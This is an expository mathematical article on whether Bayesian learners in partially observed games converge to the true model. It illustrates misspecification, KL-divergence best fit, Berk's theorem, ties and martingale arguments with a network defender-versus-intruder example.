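# Do Bayesian learners in partially observed games converge to the true model?

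## The learning problem and three meanings of convergence

In a partially observed game, at least one player cannot see everything that bears on the outcome. Examples include poker, where each player sees only some of the cards, as well as network security and bargaining. A player in such a game often does not know how the opponent plays either. One standard way to find out is Bayesian learning, in which the player assigns a probability to each model of the opponent that seems possible and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as play goes on. Statisticians have asked since the 1940s whether this procedure arrives at the true model when the learner's actions do not affect the data. Economists and game theorists later took up the harder case, in which the players' own actions produce the data. The answers differ partly because the conditions differ and partly because authors use "converge"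 for different results.

### The game

*Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (Li, Hammar and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition of a partially observed game. The game has a set of players, a set of hidden states and, for each player, a set of actions and a set of possible observations. In each round, each player receives a private observation, drawn with fixed probabilities that depend on the current state. Each player then picks an action and incurs a cost that depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The state and actions also determine the probabilities of the next state. Players remember everything they have seen and done, and a strategy maps this private history to probabilities over actions.

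The running example is a game between the defender of a computer network and an intruder. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) work it out in full in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*. An organisation runs $N$ servers. The hidden state is the number of servers the intruder controls, which starts at zero. In each round the intruder either waits or tries to take one more server, and an attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. The defender either lets things continue or recovers the servers, which returns the state to zero but interrupts service to clients. She sees only the alerts from an intrusion detection system, software that logs suspicious traffic. Ordinary clients set off alerts too. The intruder sees the state, the alerts and the defender's past actions.

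The costs give her reason both to recover servers and to wait. In the version by Li and colleagues, leaving $s$ servers in the intruder's hands costs $s^{5/4}$ per round, so one server costs 1 and ten cost about 18. A recovery costs 1 if nothing was wrong and earns 1 if something was. She knows how likely each number of alerts is in each state, which Hammar and colleagues estimated from about 100,000 measurements on a replica of a 64-server network. She does not know when the intruder chooses to attack.

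### Two things the defender does not know

The defender is uncertain about both the state (how many servers the attacker now has) and the model (what strategy the attacker is following), and needs a separate probability distribution for each.

Her *state belief* is her probability distribution over the current hidden state, given what she has seen. She bases her decisions on it. Hammar and colleagues prove that, with a single server, she has an optimal strategy of recovering the server once the probability of a break-in reaches a certain threshold. The state belief need not converge, because the state keeps changing.

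The *candidate set* is the set of models she considers possible, and the *posterior* is her probability distribution over that set after the observations so far. Before any observations, it is the prior. If the intruder's strategy stays fixed, the posterior at least has a fixed target. The candidates can be simple or complex. Hammar and colleagues describe the intruder by the number of rounds he plans ahead, so the candidate set may be just {1, 2}. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) allows candidates ranging from an opponent who picks actions at random to a rational one with beliefs of his own.

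Write $\theta$ for a candidate, and $\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')$ for the probability it gives to the intruder's action $a'$ in state $s'$. Let $f$ be the transition probabilities, $z(o\mid s)$ the probability of alert level $o$ in state $s$, $a_{t-1}$ the defender's last action, and $h_{t-1}$ all she has seen and done up to and including that action. If $\theta$ is right, Bayes' rule takes her old state belief to the new one as follows:

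$$b_t^\theta(s)=\frac{z(o_t\mid s)\sum_{s'}\sum_{a'} f(s\mid s',a_{t-1},a')\,\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\,b_{t-1}^\theta(s')}{P_\theta(o_t\mid h_{t-1})}$$

The sums work out where the state has probably gone, and the factor $z(o_t\mid s)$ then favours the states that make the new alert level likely. The denominator is the numerator added up over all states $s$. It equals the probability that candidate $\theta$ gave, in advance, to the alert level that came, and this is exactly the number that Bayes' rule for the posterior $\mu_t$ needs:

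$$\mu_t(\theta)=\frac{P_\theta(o_t\mid h_{t-1})\,\mu_{t-1}(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P_{\theta'}(o_t\mid h_{t-1})\,\mu_{t-1}(\theta')}$$

The two updates therefore depend on each other. The defender uses a candidate strategy to form the state belief, then judges that candidate by a prediction based on the state belief.

A single alert can change the defender's beliefs about both the server and the intruder. Suppose there is one server, known to be clean at the start, and every attack on it succeeds. An alert sounds in 80% of rounds if the server is compromised and in 20% if it is clean. The defender thinks the intruder is equally likely to be patient, attacking with probability 0.1 each round, or aggressive, attacking with probability 0.5. She does nothing in the first round, and an alert sounds. The probability of that alert was 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 if the intruder is patient and 0.5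 if he is aggressive, so her posterior probability that he is aggressive rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. The probability that the server is now compromised is 0.31 if he is patient and 0.80 if he is aggressive. Weighting these by her posterior gives 0.63 overall.

Keeping one state belief per candidate, as here, is equivalent to keeping a single joint distribution over states and models, which is what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi propose. This takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates, so Hammar and colleagues keep only one state belief. Each round, their defender draws one candidate at random from the posterior, her *conjecture*, acts as if it were true, and computes her state belief from it. She then uses that belief to judge all the candidates, including those that would have led her to a different belief.

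An even simpler option is to leave the opponent out of the model and treat his behaviour as noise in the environment. This gives a partially observable Markov decision process, a one-player problem with a hidden state. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) uses this form for a defender who cannot see an attacker's progress. The player still has a belief about the state, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that if the transition probabilities are static, she can never revise her view of the opponent, however long they play. In that case there is no posterior over opponents that could converge.

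A learner is *misspecified* if her candidate set does not contain the true model. Hammar and colleagues illustrate this with NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Security researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion, but its purpose was destruction. A defender who considers only models of extortionists will never identify the attacker as a saboteur, even if she updates her beliefs correctly.

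### Measuring how badly a model fits

To say which candidate comes closest to the truth one needs a measure of misfit, and Bayes' rule turns out to dictate which. Take a single observation $o$, to which the truth gave probability $p(o)$ and a candidate gave $q(o)$. The *log-likelihood ratio* is $\ln\big(p(o)/q(o)\big)$, which is positive when the truth predicted the observation better. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, is the average of this quantity when the observations come from the truth:

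$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_o p(o)\,\ln\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value (Liang 2022, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*). If alerts sound in half of all rounds and the candidate predicts nine in ten, the divergence is 0.51. If alerts sound in nine rounds out of ten and the candidate predicts half, it is 0.37.

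The divergence is asymmetric because it averages over data that only the truth generates, so for a learner the truth always comes first in the formula. If alerts sometimes sound, a candidate that rules them out has infinite divergence from the truth, and the first alert eliminates it. If alerts never sound and the candidate expects them half the time, each quiet round only halves the candidate's odds against the truth, and the divergence is $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

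In a game, a model's predictions also depend on the situation, so the divergence must be averaged over situations. Hammar and colleagues treat each belief about the state as a situation and weight it by its *empirical occupancy*, the fraction of past rounds in which it occurred. The *best-fitting models* are the candidates with the smallest average divergence. A defender who plays differently encounters different situations, and so may end up with different best-fitting models.

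### What "the learner converges" can mean

**Bayesian consistency** means that the posterior concentrates on every neighbourhood of the true model. With a finite list of candidates, the probability of the true one goes to 1. In one simulation by Hammar and colleagues, the intruder planned one round ahead, and the defender considered two possibilities, that the intruder planned one round ahead or two. Her posterior had settled on the correct one after five rounds. This helped her because her costs rose with the gap between her conjecture and the truth.

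**Correct prediction** means that the probabilities the learner gives to her own future observations approach the true ones. Liang distinguishes this from Bayesian consistency using a coin of unknown bias, where consistency means learning the bias and correct prediction means giving nearly the right probability to every event about the remaining flips. The strong form, which goes back to a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, covers all future events at once, including those about the infinitely distant future. A weaker form covers only the next observation or the next few. Game theorists often need only correct prediction. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses the strong form to prove that a player whose prior gives positive weight to the opponent's true strategy learns to predict the path of play.

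Players can learn to predict correctly without Bayesian consistency. If a defender recovers her servers every third round and the intruder therefore never holds three of them, she cannot distinguish an intruder who would turn reckless on holding three from one who would not. She can come to predict her alerts perfectly and never learn which of the two she faces. Economists call a resting point of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) explain in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that players' beliefs there are right about everything that happens but may be wrong about what never happens. Missing data alone can cause this, even when no player's model is misspecified.

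**Best fit.** The posterior concentrates on the best-fitting models, whether or not the truth is among them. Robert Berk proved a theorem of this kind for independent observations in 1966. In a small example from Liang, a signal takes the value *a* with frequency 2/3, but the learner considers only the frequencies 4/5 and 1/2. Their divergences from the true frequency, in natural logarithms, are about 0.049 and 0.057. The difference is small, but with enough data she becomes certain of 4/5. Hammar and colleagues found a similar result in the intrusion game. Every attack succeeded and the defender considered success rates only up to 0.8, but her posterior still concentrated on the candidates that fitted best.

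Li and colleagues call a best-fitting candidate a *consistent conjecture*. The term can mislead, because Bayesian consistency means convergence to the truth, while a consistent conjecture is only the best fit among the candidates considered and may lie far from the true parameter.

If the true model is in the candidate set, it has divergence zero, and the best-fitting models are those that make the same predictions as it does in the situations visited. Convergence to the best-fitting models then implies correct prediction, at least on average over those situations. It also implies Bayesian consistency if no other candidate fits as well as the true model. A misspecified learner cannot be Bayesian consistent, because her candidate set excludes the true model. She may still predict correctly if some wrong candidate agrees with the truth in every situation that play reaches. Liang's learner,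 however, forever expects *a* four times in five but sees it two times in three.

Which of these results a learner gets depends on several conditions. Evidence against each inferior candidate must accumulate even though the rounds are not independent. The prior must give weight to the true model or something near it. Play must produce observations that distinguish the candidates, and according to *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), reaching every situation in which the opponent must choose is not enough for that. Because the learner's own actions affect which data it sees, beliefs and behaviour can reach a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where each player acts optimally on the models that best fit the data this play generates. The opponent may also be learning, so the strategy to be learned can change; when Hammar and colleagues changed the number of clients on the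 network at every step, the defender's posterior did not settle. The opponent may also act on private information, in which case, Li and colleagues argue, the posterior can miss the true strategy even when it is among the candidates.

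## Posterior odds and the likelihood-ratio argument

The mathematics is easiest when every round is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution. The intrusion game reduces to this case if the defender recovers her single server at the end of every round, whatever she has seen, and the intruder attacks with the same probability each round. As before, an alert sounds in 80% of rounds when the server is compromised and in 20% when it is clean. If the intruder attacks with probability 1/6, alerts sound in 30% of rounds (1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.2), and an alert in one round does not change the chance of an alert in the next.

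The defender considers only two candidate models. In one, there is no intruder, and ordinary clients set off alerts in 20% of rounds. In the other, an aggressive intruder attacks half the time, and alerts sound in 50% of rounds. Both are wrong, so her set of models is misspecified, but the alerts will still move her beliefs towards one of them.

### From Bayes' rule to the KL gap

Call the candidates $A$ and $B$, and let $q_A(o)$ and $q_B(o)$ be the probabilities they give to an observation $o$. In the ratio of their posterior weights the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels. Since the rounds are independent, the ratios of the two candidates' probabilities from successive rounds simply multiply:

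$$\frac{\mu_t(A)}{\mu_t(B)}=\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{q_A(o_i)}{q_B(o_i)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds of $A$ against $B$, and the first factor on the right is the prior odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. One can also bring in the true probability $p(o_i)$, which the learner does not know, because it cancels:

$$\ln\frac{\mu_t(A)}{\mu_t(B)}=\ln\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left[\ln\frac{p(o_i)}{q_B(o_i)}-\ln\frac{p(o_i)}{q_A(o_i)}\right]$$

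Each bracket is the log-likelihood ratio of $B$ minus that of $A$. The brackets are independent draws from one distribution, so by the law of large numbers their average tends to its expected value with probability one. The expected log-likelihood ratio of a candidate is its KL divergence from the truth, and the log prior odds shrink to nothing when divided by $t$. Hence

$$\frac1t\ln\frac{\mu_t(A)}{\mu_t(B)}\;\longrightarrow\;D(p\,\|\,q_B)-D(p\,\|\,q_A)$$

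The right side is the *KL gap*. If $A$ fits better, the gap is positive, and the odds of $B$ against $A$ fall roughly like $e^{-t\times\text{gap}}$. This is essentially Liang's argument for why the KL divergence, rather than another measure of distance, determines what a Bayesian ends up believing.

For the defender, the no-intruder candidate has a divergence of $0.3\ln(0.3/0.2)+0.7\ln(0.7/0.8)\approx 0.028$ nats, and the aggressive one $0.3\ln(0.3/0.5)+0.7\ln(0.7/0.5)\approx 0.082$ nats, a gap of 0.054 nats per round. Each alert multiplies the odds in favour of "no intruder" by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each quiet round multiplies them by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If she starts with even odds and hears 30 alerts in 100 rounds, the odds reach $0.4^{30}\times1.6^{70}\approx 224$ to 1. She is then more than 99% sure that nobody is attacking, although the intruder attacks every sixth round.

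A strong prior only delays this. If she started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the aggressive intruder, she would need about 128 rounds at the average pace to get back to even odds. The odds also need not drift towards the candidate whose alert rate is numerically closer to the true rate. If alerts sounded in 34.5% of rounds, 20% would be closer than 50%, but the odds would drift towards 50%, because the two divergences are equal at about 33.9% and the 50% candidate has the smaller one above that rate.

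The formula compares candidates only with each other. After 1,000 rounds and 300 alerts, the odds for "no intruder" exceed $10^{23}$ to 1, although the true model makes that record more than a trillion times as probable as "no intruder" does. In an extreme example from Liang, a learner believes that a signal takes the value *a* with probability either $q$, which is above one half, or $1-q$, but the signal is always *a*. She becomes certain of $q$, and so increasingly confident that *b* will occur at the rate $1-q$, although it never has. A posterior close to 1 is therefore not evidence that the model is good. If the defender had included the correct attack rate of one in six among her candidates, the odds would typically have favored it over "no intruder" by about 17 to 1 after 100 rounds.

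### How long the gap takes to show

The figure of 224 to 1 assumes exactly 30 alerts. The actual number varies, and in about 22% of 100-round histories there are 34 or more, enough for the odds to favour the aggressive intruder. The log odds drift by an average of 0.054 per round, with a standard deviation of about 0.64. Over $t$ rounds the total drift grows in proportion to $t$ and the standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt t$, so the drift eventually becomes larger. The two are equal after about 140 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the odds still favour the aggressive intruder in fewer than one history in 200.

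Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this delay because biologists kept getting suspiciously high posterior probabilities for evolutionary trees. They found that Bayesian model selection "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." In one of their examples, the coin is fair and the candidates for the probability of heads are 0.42 and 0.6. Because 0.42 is closer to the truth, its posterior probability must approach 1 as the number of tosses grows. Yet after 1,000 tosses, 14.8% of datasets give 0.6 a posterior above 0.99, and the chance of such a result stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611.

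They add that this does not happen with the candidates 0.4 and 0.42, which are wrong in the same direction. The KL gap is 0.0074 per toss in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the noise. A toss moves the log odds between 0.42 and 0.6 by about 0.36, but moves the log odds between 0.4 and 0.42 by only about 0.04, because two similar candidates react to each toss in nearly the same way. The accumulated drift matches the accumulated noise after some 2,400 tosses for the opposed pair and after about 30 for the similar pair. The gap therefore gives the eventual rate of learning, and the ratio of noise to gap determines how long a player may be confidently wrong before that rate shows in the player's beliefs.

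The posterior depends on the data only through the observed frequencies, so the order of the observations doesn't matter. If $f_t$ is the distribution of outcomes seen so far, the log-likelihood of the data under a candidate $q$ equals $-t\,D(f_t\,\|\,q)$ plus a term that is the same for all candidates. The likelihood therefore ranks candidates by their divergence from $f_t$. In *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) use this identity to bound the posterior weight of all candidates whose divergence from $f_t$ exceeds the minimum by more than some $\varepsilon$. For any $\alpha$ below 1, that weight is at most a constant times $e^{-\alpha\varepsilon t}$. The bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about the process that generates them, provided that there are finitely many outcomes and the prior does not get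 too thin anywhere on its support.

### Berk's theorem

With a finite list of candidates, the odds argument shows that the posterior odds of each worse-fitting candidate relative to a best-fitting one tend to 0, so the posterior weight of the best-fitting set tends to 1. With a continuum of candidates this argument no longer suffices, because infinitely many worse-fitting candidates might together keep some weight. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior is still confined in the limit to a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which depends on the candidates, the prior's support and the true distribution. In the setting here, it is the set of best-fitting models.

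Esponda and Pouzo give a version with a rate. Let $C$ be any closed set of candidates that contains none of the best-fitting ones, and let $\rho_C$ be the gap between the smallest divergence in $C$ and the smallest divergence overall. Then there is a finite constant $L$ such that

$$\mu_t(C)\le L\,e^{-t(\rho_C-\varepsilon_t)}$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ tends to zero with probability one. This is the exponential decay from the two-candidate case, now for a whole region of candidates at once.

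Suppose the defender is sure there is an intruder who attacks in at least a third of rounds, and puts a uniform prior on attack rates from a third to one. The corresponding alert rates run from 40% to 80%. If the true alert rate is 30%, the best fit is the lowest attack rate she allows, with a divergence of 0.022. If $C$ is the set of attack rates of at least a half, the smallest divergence in $C$ is 0.082, so the posterior weight of $C$ falls exponentially at a rate of about 0.061 per round.

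The proof compares the top and bottom of Bayes' rule. Write $D_t(\theta)$ for the average log-likelihood ratio of candidate $\theta$ over the first $t$ rounds. Then

$$\mu_t(C)=\frac{\int_C e^{-t D_t(\theta)}\,\mu_0(d\theta)}{\int_\Theta e^{-t D_t(\theta)}\,\mu_0(d\theta)}$$

where $\Theta$ is the whole candidate set. By the law of large numbers $D_t(\theta)$ tends to the KL divergence $D(\theta)$ for each candidate separately. That is too weak for an integral over infinitely many of them, since at any given time some candidate might still be far from its limit. Esponda and Pouzo therefore assume that the probability a candidate gives to an observation varies continuously with the candidate. They also assume that the true and the candidate probabilities of an observation $y$ never differ by more than a factor $M(y)$ whose average is finite. With a bounded parameter set, this makes $D_t$ approach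 $D$ at the same pace everywhere. It also excludes candidates that give probability zero to something that can happen.

Let $D_{\min}$ be the smallest divergence. Every candidate in $C$ has a divergence of at least $D_{\min}+\rho_C$, so the numerator is at most about $e^{-t(D_{\min}+\rho_C)}$. Here we again use the compactness of the parameter set (it is closed and bounded), which guarantees that $\rho_C$ is strictly positive. Without it, $C$ could contain an infinite sequence of candidates whose divergences approach $D_{\min}$, and $\rho_C$ would be zero.

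The denominator must not shrink as fast. Let $N$ be the candidates whose divergence is within $\rho_C/2$ of the minimum. They alone contribute at least about $\mu_0(N)\,e^{-t(D_{\min}+\rho_C/2)}$, and $\mu_0(N)$ is positive because Esponda and Pouzo assume a prior density bounded away from zero. (Weaker conditions on the prior can do the same job.) Dividing, one gets

$$\mu_t(C)\le\frac{1}{\mu_0(N)}\,e^{-t(\rho_C/2-\varepsilon_t)}$$

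This is only half the promised rate, and their proof sketch stops here. The factor of one half is an artefact of the choice of $N$. If $N$ contains only candidates within a hundredth of $\rho_C$ of the minimum, the rate rises to 99% of the gap, but the constant is larger because a smaller $N$ has less prior weight.

The theorem concerns the weight outside a fixed neighbourhood of the best fit. Inside it, the posterior narrows more slowly, at a rate that depends on the shape of the divergence near its minimum. Where the divergence grows with the square of the distance, candidates within about $1/\sqrt t$ of the minimum remain plausible after $t$ observations. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006), which extends the theory to candidate sets that finitely many parameters cannot describe, also gives a case in which the posterior narrows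 faster. The data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner allows only means of 1 or more. The best fit is 1, the edge of what she allows, and the divergence at first rises linearly from there, so the posterior closes in on 1 at the rate $1/t$. The same holds for the defender who insists on an attack rate of at least a third, whose false assumption makes her posterior narrow faster.

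Learning tends to be quicker when the model is correctly specified, meaning that the smallest divergence is zero. If there is no intruder, the gap between the defender's original two candidates is 0.193 instead of 0.054, and 20 alerts in 100 rounds give odds of about 230 million to 1. The theorem applies whether or not the model is correctly specified, and the same is true of non-Bayesian methods. Halbert White showed in 1982 that the candidate under which the data are most probable also converges to the one with the smallest divergence.

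### Ties

Under Berk's theorem, the posterior weight concentrates on the best-fitting set, but the theorem doesn't determine how the weight is distributed within that set. With two best-fitting candidates, the weight may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with an example they trace to Berk. A coin is fair, but the learner considers only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 for heads. Both have a divergence of 0.144, so the gap in divergence is zero.

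Each tail multiplies the odds of 0.25 against 0.75 by 3, and each head divides them by 3. If the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are 3 to the power of tails minus heads, so five more tails than heads gives odds of 243 to 1, a posterior of 0.996 on 0.25. The log odds are a random walk that moves by $\ln 3\approx1.1$ at every toss and has no drift. With probability one, such a walk reaches every level and returns to its starting point infinitely often. Whatever her prior, the learner therefore alternates forever between near certainty of 0.25 and near certainty of 0.75. Her forecast for the next toss swings between 25% and 75% heads and never settles on the correct 50%.

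The swings do not die down. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a coin of this kind to show that a posterior need not converge when the true model has no prior weight. It measures the swings with the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the lead of heads over tails, or of tails over heads, comes close to $\sqrt{2t\ln\ln t}$ again and again. Around the millionth toss this is a lead of about 2,300, and the odds at such a peak have more than a thousand digits. The lead still returns to zero, but the average time it takes is infinite. Someone who observes the learner at one moment, or even for a long while, will therefore probably find it nearly certain of one model.

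Yang and Zhu calculated the learner's posterior when the candidates are 0.4 and 0.6 and the coin is fair. The posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, 8.8% of those with 10,000, 2.8% with 100,000 and 0.9% with a million. So with more data the learner is more likely to be nearly certain. Half the time she favours one candidate and half the time the other, although the data contain no evidence for either. Yang and Zhu call this behaviour "ugly". They think it is probably a major cause of the spuriously high probabilities for evolutionary trees, where the models compared are all somewhat wrong and often about equally so.

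Adding the fair coin to the candidates removes the problem. The log-likelihood of each of the other two then falls behind the fair coin's by an average of 0.144 per toss, which after 100 tosses typically means odds of more than a million to 1. Exact ties between wrong candidates are also a coincidence. If the true probability of heads were 0.51 and the fair coin were not a candidate, the learner would eventually settle on 0.75. But a near-tie behaves like a tie for a long time. At 0.51, the log odds drift toward 0.75 by only about 0.02 per toss, while each toss moves them up or down by 1.1, so the total drift takes about 2,500 tosses to match the random variation.

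The learner needs the gap multiplied by $t$ to grow without limit, so a unique best fit at each moment is not enough. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with 1/4 and 3/4 as the candidate probabilities of heads and a sequence that strictly alternates, beginning with a head. After every odd number of tosses there is one more head than tails, so 3/4 is the only best fit to the observed frequencies. But its odds at each of these points are only 3 to 1, because its advantage per toss is inversely proportional to the number of tosses.

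Candidates can also tie because they make the same predictions. If there are finitely many, the odds between them stay at their prior values whatever the data. Yang and Zhu describe an intermediate case, in which a learner asks whether a balance's bias is negative or positive when it actually has none. As she gets closer to the true bias of zero, the two hypotheses become more alike. If she assumes the correct measurement error, the posterior probability of a negative bias behaves across large datasets like a random number between 0 and 1.

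With a continuum of candidate models, Bayesian updating can select even among those that make identical predictions. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, gives the example of a worker with a disappointing career, whose ability $q$ and circumstances $c$ are numbers between 0 and 1. She observes two noisy measures of her results, with averages $q(c-d)$ and $q(q-c)$, where $d$ is a known constant between 0 and 1. Both averages are in fact zero. Two explanations fit this perfectly. Either she has no ability ($q=0$), in which case her circumstances can be anything, or her ability and circumstances both equal $d$, which makes both differences zero.

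After $t$ observations, the candidates that remain plausible are those with a divergence of at most about $1/t$. They form a strip around the line $q=0$ whose width, and therefore area, is about $1/\sqrt t$, and a disc around the single point $(d,d)$ with radius about $1/\sqrt t$ and area about $1/t$. A smooth prior gives each region weight roughly in proportion to its area, so the odds in favour of "no ability" grow like $\sqrt t$, a factor of about 100 after 10,000 observations. This growth has no limit, but it is far slower than the exponential growth of the odds against a worse-fitting candidate. Jin proves a general version in which, for any smooth, everywhere positive prior, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting candidates that have the most near-equivalents around them.

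If the worker's ability and circumstances are both $d$, she wrongly becomes certain that she has no ability, even though her candidate set contains the truth, her prior gives it positive density, and her predictions become correct. Jin notes that a correctly specified learner can fail to learn the truth in this way only if the truth lies in a set to which her prior gives probability zero. Here that set is the single point $(d,d)$.

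## Average log-likelihood ratios when observations depend on the past

In the last section, the defender recovered her server at the end of every round, so the rounds were independent draws from one distribution. If she leaves the server alone, a break-in in one round makes alerts more likely in the next. If she changes her behaviour in response to alerts, her past observations also affect what she can observe later. The formula for the posterior odds still holds in both cases, as long as each candidate's probability for an observation is conditional on everything she has seen before. The ordinary law of large numbers, under which the average log-likelihood ratio converged to a KL divergence, does not apply to such data, but a law of large numbers for martingales can replace it.

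### Separating the surprise from the expectation

Let $p_t(o)$ and $q_t(o)$ be the probabilities that the truth and a candidate give to observation $o$ in round $t$, given the history up to then. The log-likelihood ratio of the round is $\ell_t=\ln\big(p_t(o_t)/q_t(o_t)\big)$. Just before the round, its expected value is $D_t=D(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$, the KL divergence between the two forecasts for that round. Subtract one from the other:

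$$X_t=\ell_t-D_t$$

Given any history, the expected value of $X_t$ is zero. A sequence with this property is a sequence of *martingale differences*, and its running total is a *martingale*. A gambler in a fair casino can choose each stake based on his earlier wins and losses, but every bet still has an expected gain of zero. Similarly, the defender's choice of action can change how widely $X_t$ varies but not its mean.

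The average log-likelihood ratio is the average of the $D_t$ plus the average of the $X_t$, so it remains to show that the latter goes to zero. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, do this for players who repeat a game and learn from its outcomes. They divide each term by its round number before adding:

$$S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{X_i}{i}$$

This is again a martingale. Any two of the $X_i$ are uncorrelated, because the later one has expected value zero given the earlier one. The expected value of $S_t^2$ is therefore the sum of the expected values of $X_i^2/i^2$. If every $X_i$ has variance at most $V$, that sum is at most $V(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots)\approx1.64\,V$ for every $t$. A martingale whose mean square stays bounded converges to a finite limit with probability one.

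Kronecker's lemma does the rest. Since $X_i=i\,(S_i-S_{i-1})$, with $S_0=0$, rearranging the sum gives

$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}X_i=S_t-\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}S_i$$

If $S_t$ converges, the average of its earlier values converges to the same limit, so the difference between $S_t$ and that average goes to zero. The difference between the average log-likelihood ratio and the average of the $D_t$ then also goes to zero with probability one.

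Dependence between rounds does not make the noise worse either. Because the $X_i$ are uncorrelated, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total grows like $\sqrt t$, as it does with independent rounds. The same law has other versions. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), which studies people who commit the gambler's fallacy and whose decisions to stop determine what data they get, uses one from Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack. In that version, the martingale divided by $t$ converges to zero if its quadratic variation, the running sum of its squared steps, grows at most in proportion to $t$.

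### A target that can move

The law says only that the average ratio follows the average of the $D_t$. Whether the latter settles is another matter. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, consider a learner who chooses one of finitely many actions in each round and then sees a consequence, whose distribution depends only on the action. Here $D_t$ depends only on the action too, so its average is the KL divergence weighted by the empirical occupancy:

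$$K(\theta,\sigma_t)=\sum_x \sigma_t(x)\,D\big(p_x\,\|\,q_{\theta,x}\big)$$

where $\sigma_t(x)$ is the fraction of rounds in which she has taken action $x$. They prove that the average log-likelihood ratio of $\theta$ minus $K(\theta,\sigma_t)$ goes to zero with probability one, at the same pace for all candidates, and whatever rule the learner uses to pick her actions.

The following example shows what happens if $\sigma_t$ keeps changing. The defender again recovers her server after every round, and the intruder again attacks in one round out of six. The defender now has a second detector, which catches as many break-ins as the old one but gives a false alarm in 1% of clean rounds instead of 20%. She can run only one detector at a time. As the last section showed, the old detector's data favour "no intruder" over "aggressive intruder" by 0.054 nats per round. The new detector sounds in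 about 14% of rounds, whereas "no intruder" predicts 1%. The divergences are 0.253 for "no intruder" and 0.166 for "aggressive intruder", so the new detector's data favour "aggressive intruder" by 0.087 nats per round.

Overall, "no intruder" fits better if she has used the old detector in more than about 62% of rounds. Suppose she switches detectors in blocks, each twice as long as all the earlier ones together. The old detector's share of rounds then swings between a quarter and three quarters forever. "No intruder" is ahead by 0.019 nats per round at three quarters, and the aggressive intruder is ahead by 0.052 at one quarter. The total lead is the lead per round times $t$, so as $t$ grows, her posterior moves back and forth between near certainty of one model and near certainty of the other, even though the law of large numbers holds throughout.

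Esponda and colleagues show that the posterior keeps up with such a target. At each late round it puts nearly all its weight on candidates whose divergence, weighted by the frequencies so far, is close to the current minimum. The proof resembles the one for Berk's theorem, except that the best fit now wanders, so the prior must give enough weight to the neighbourhood of every possible best fit. They show that there is a smallest such weight, $\kappa_\varepsilon$, over all possible action frequencies, and that it is positive. This follows from the continuity of the divergence and the compactness of the set of frequencies. The posterior weight of the candidates that miss the current minimum by $\varepsilon$ or more is then, from some round on, at most

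$$\frac{1}{\kappa_\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon t/4}$$

The 2016 paper had a weaker result that held only if the players' behaviour converged. Even the stronger result does not guarantee that the current best fit wins. As with the strictly alternating coin in the last section, a candidate can repeatedly be the best fit by a margin too small to matter.

### Why the ratios need a bound

The argument above assumed that the variance of $X_t$ stays below a fixed number. Esponda and colleagues ensure this by requiring, for each action, a single function of the consequence that bounds the absolute log-likelihood ratios of all candidates and whose square has a finite mean. The intrusion game meets this requirement because every forecast of an alert is a mixture of 80% and 20%. All the probabilities therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and no log-likelihood ratio exceeds $\ln 4\approx1.39$ in absolute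 value.

When the bound fails, the cause is the candidate's log-probability. The proof in the 2016 paper uses the fact that an observation with true probability $p$ adds at most $p(\ln p)^2$ to the mean square of the true model's log-probability, and this amount is never more than about 0.54. The candidate's log-probability has no such limit, because the true model may often produce observations to which the candidate gives almost zero probability.

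Suppose that in round $t$ a network outage occurs with probability $1/t$, independently of the past, and that a candidate gives it probability $e^{-t}$. The expected log-likelihood ratio is

$$\frac1t\,(t-\ln t)+\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)\ln\frac{1-1/t}{1-e^{-t}}\;\longrightarrow\;1$$

So the average of the $D_t$ tends to 1, but the average ratio does not converge. The outage probabilities $1/t$ add up to infinity and the rounds are independent, so there will be infinitely many outages. An outage in round $t$ adds $t-\ln t$ to the sum of the ratios, which raises the running average by almost 1. In quiet rounds the ratio is almost zero, so the average decays like $1/t$ until the next outage. The chance of no outage between rounds $t$ and $2t$ is one half, so the average often halves before it jumps again.

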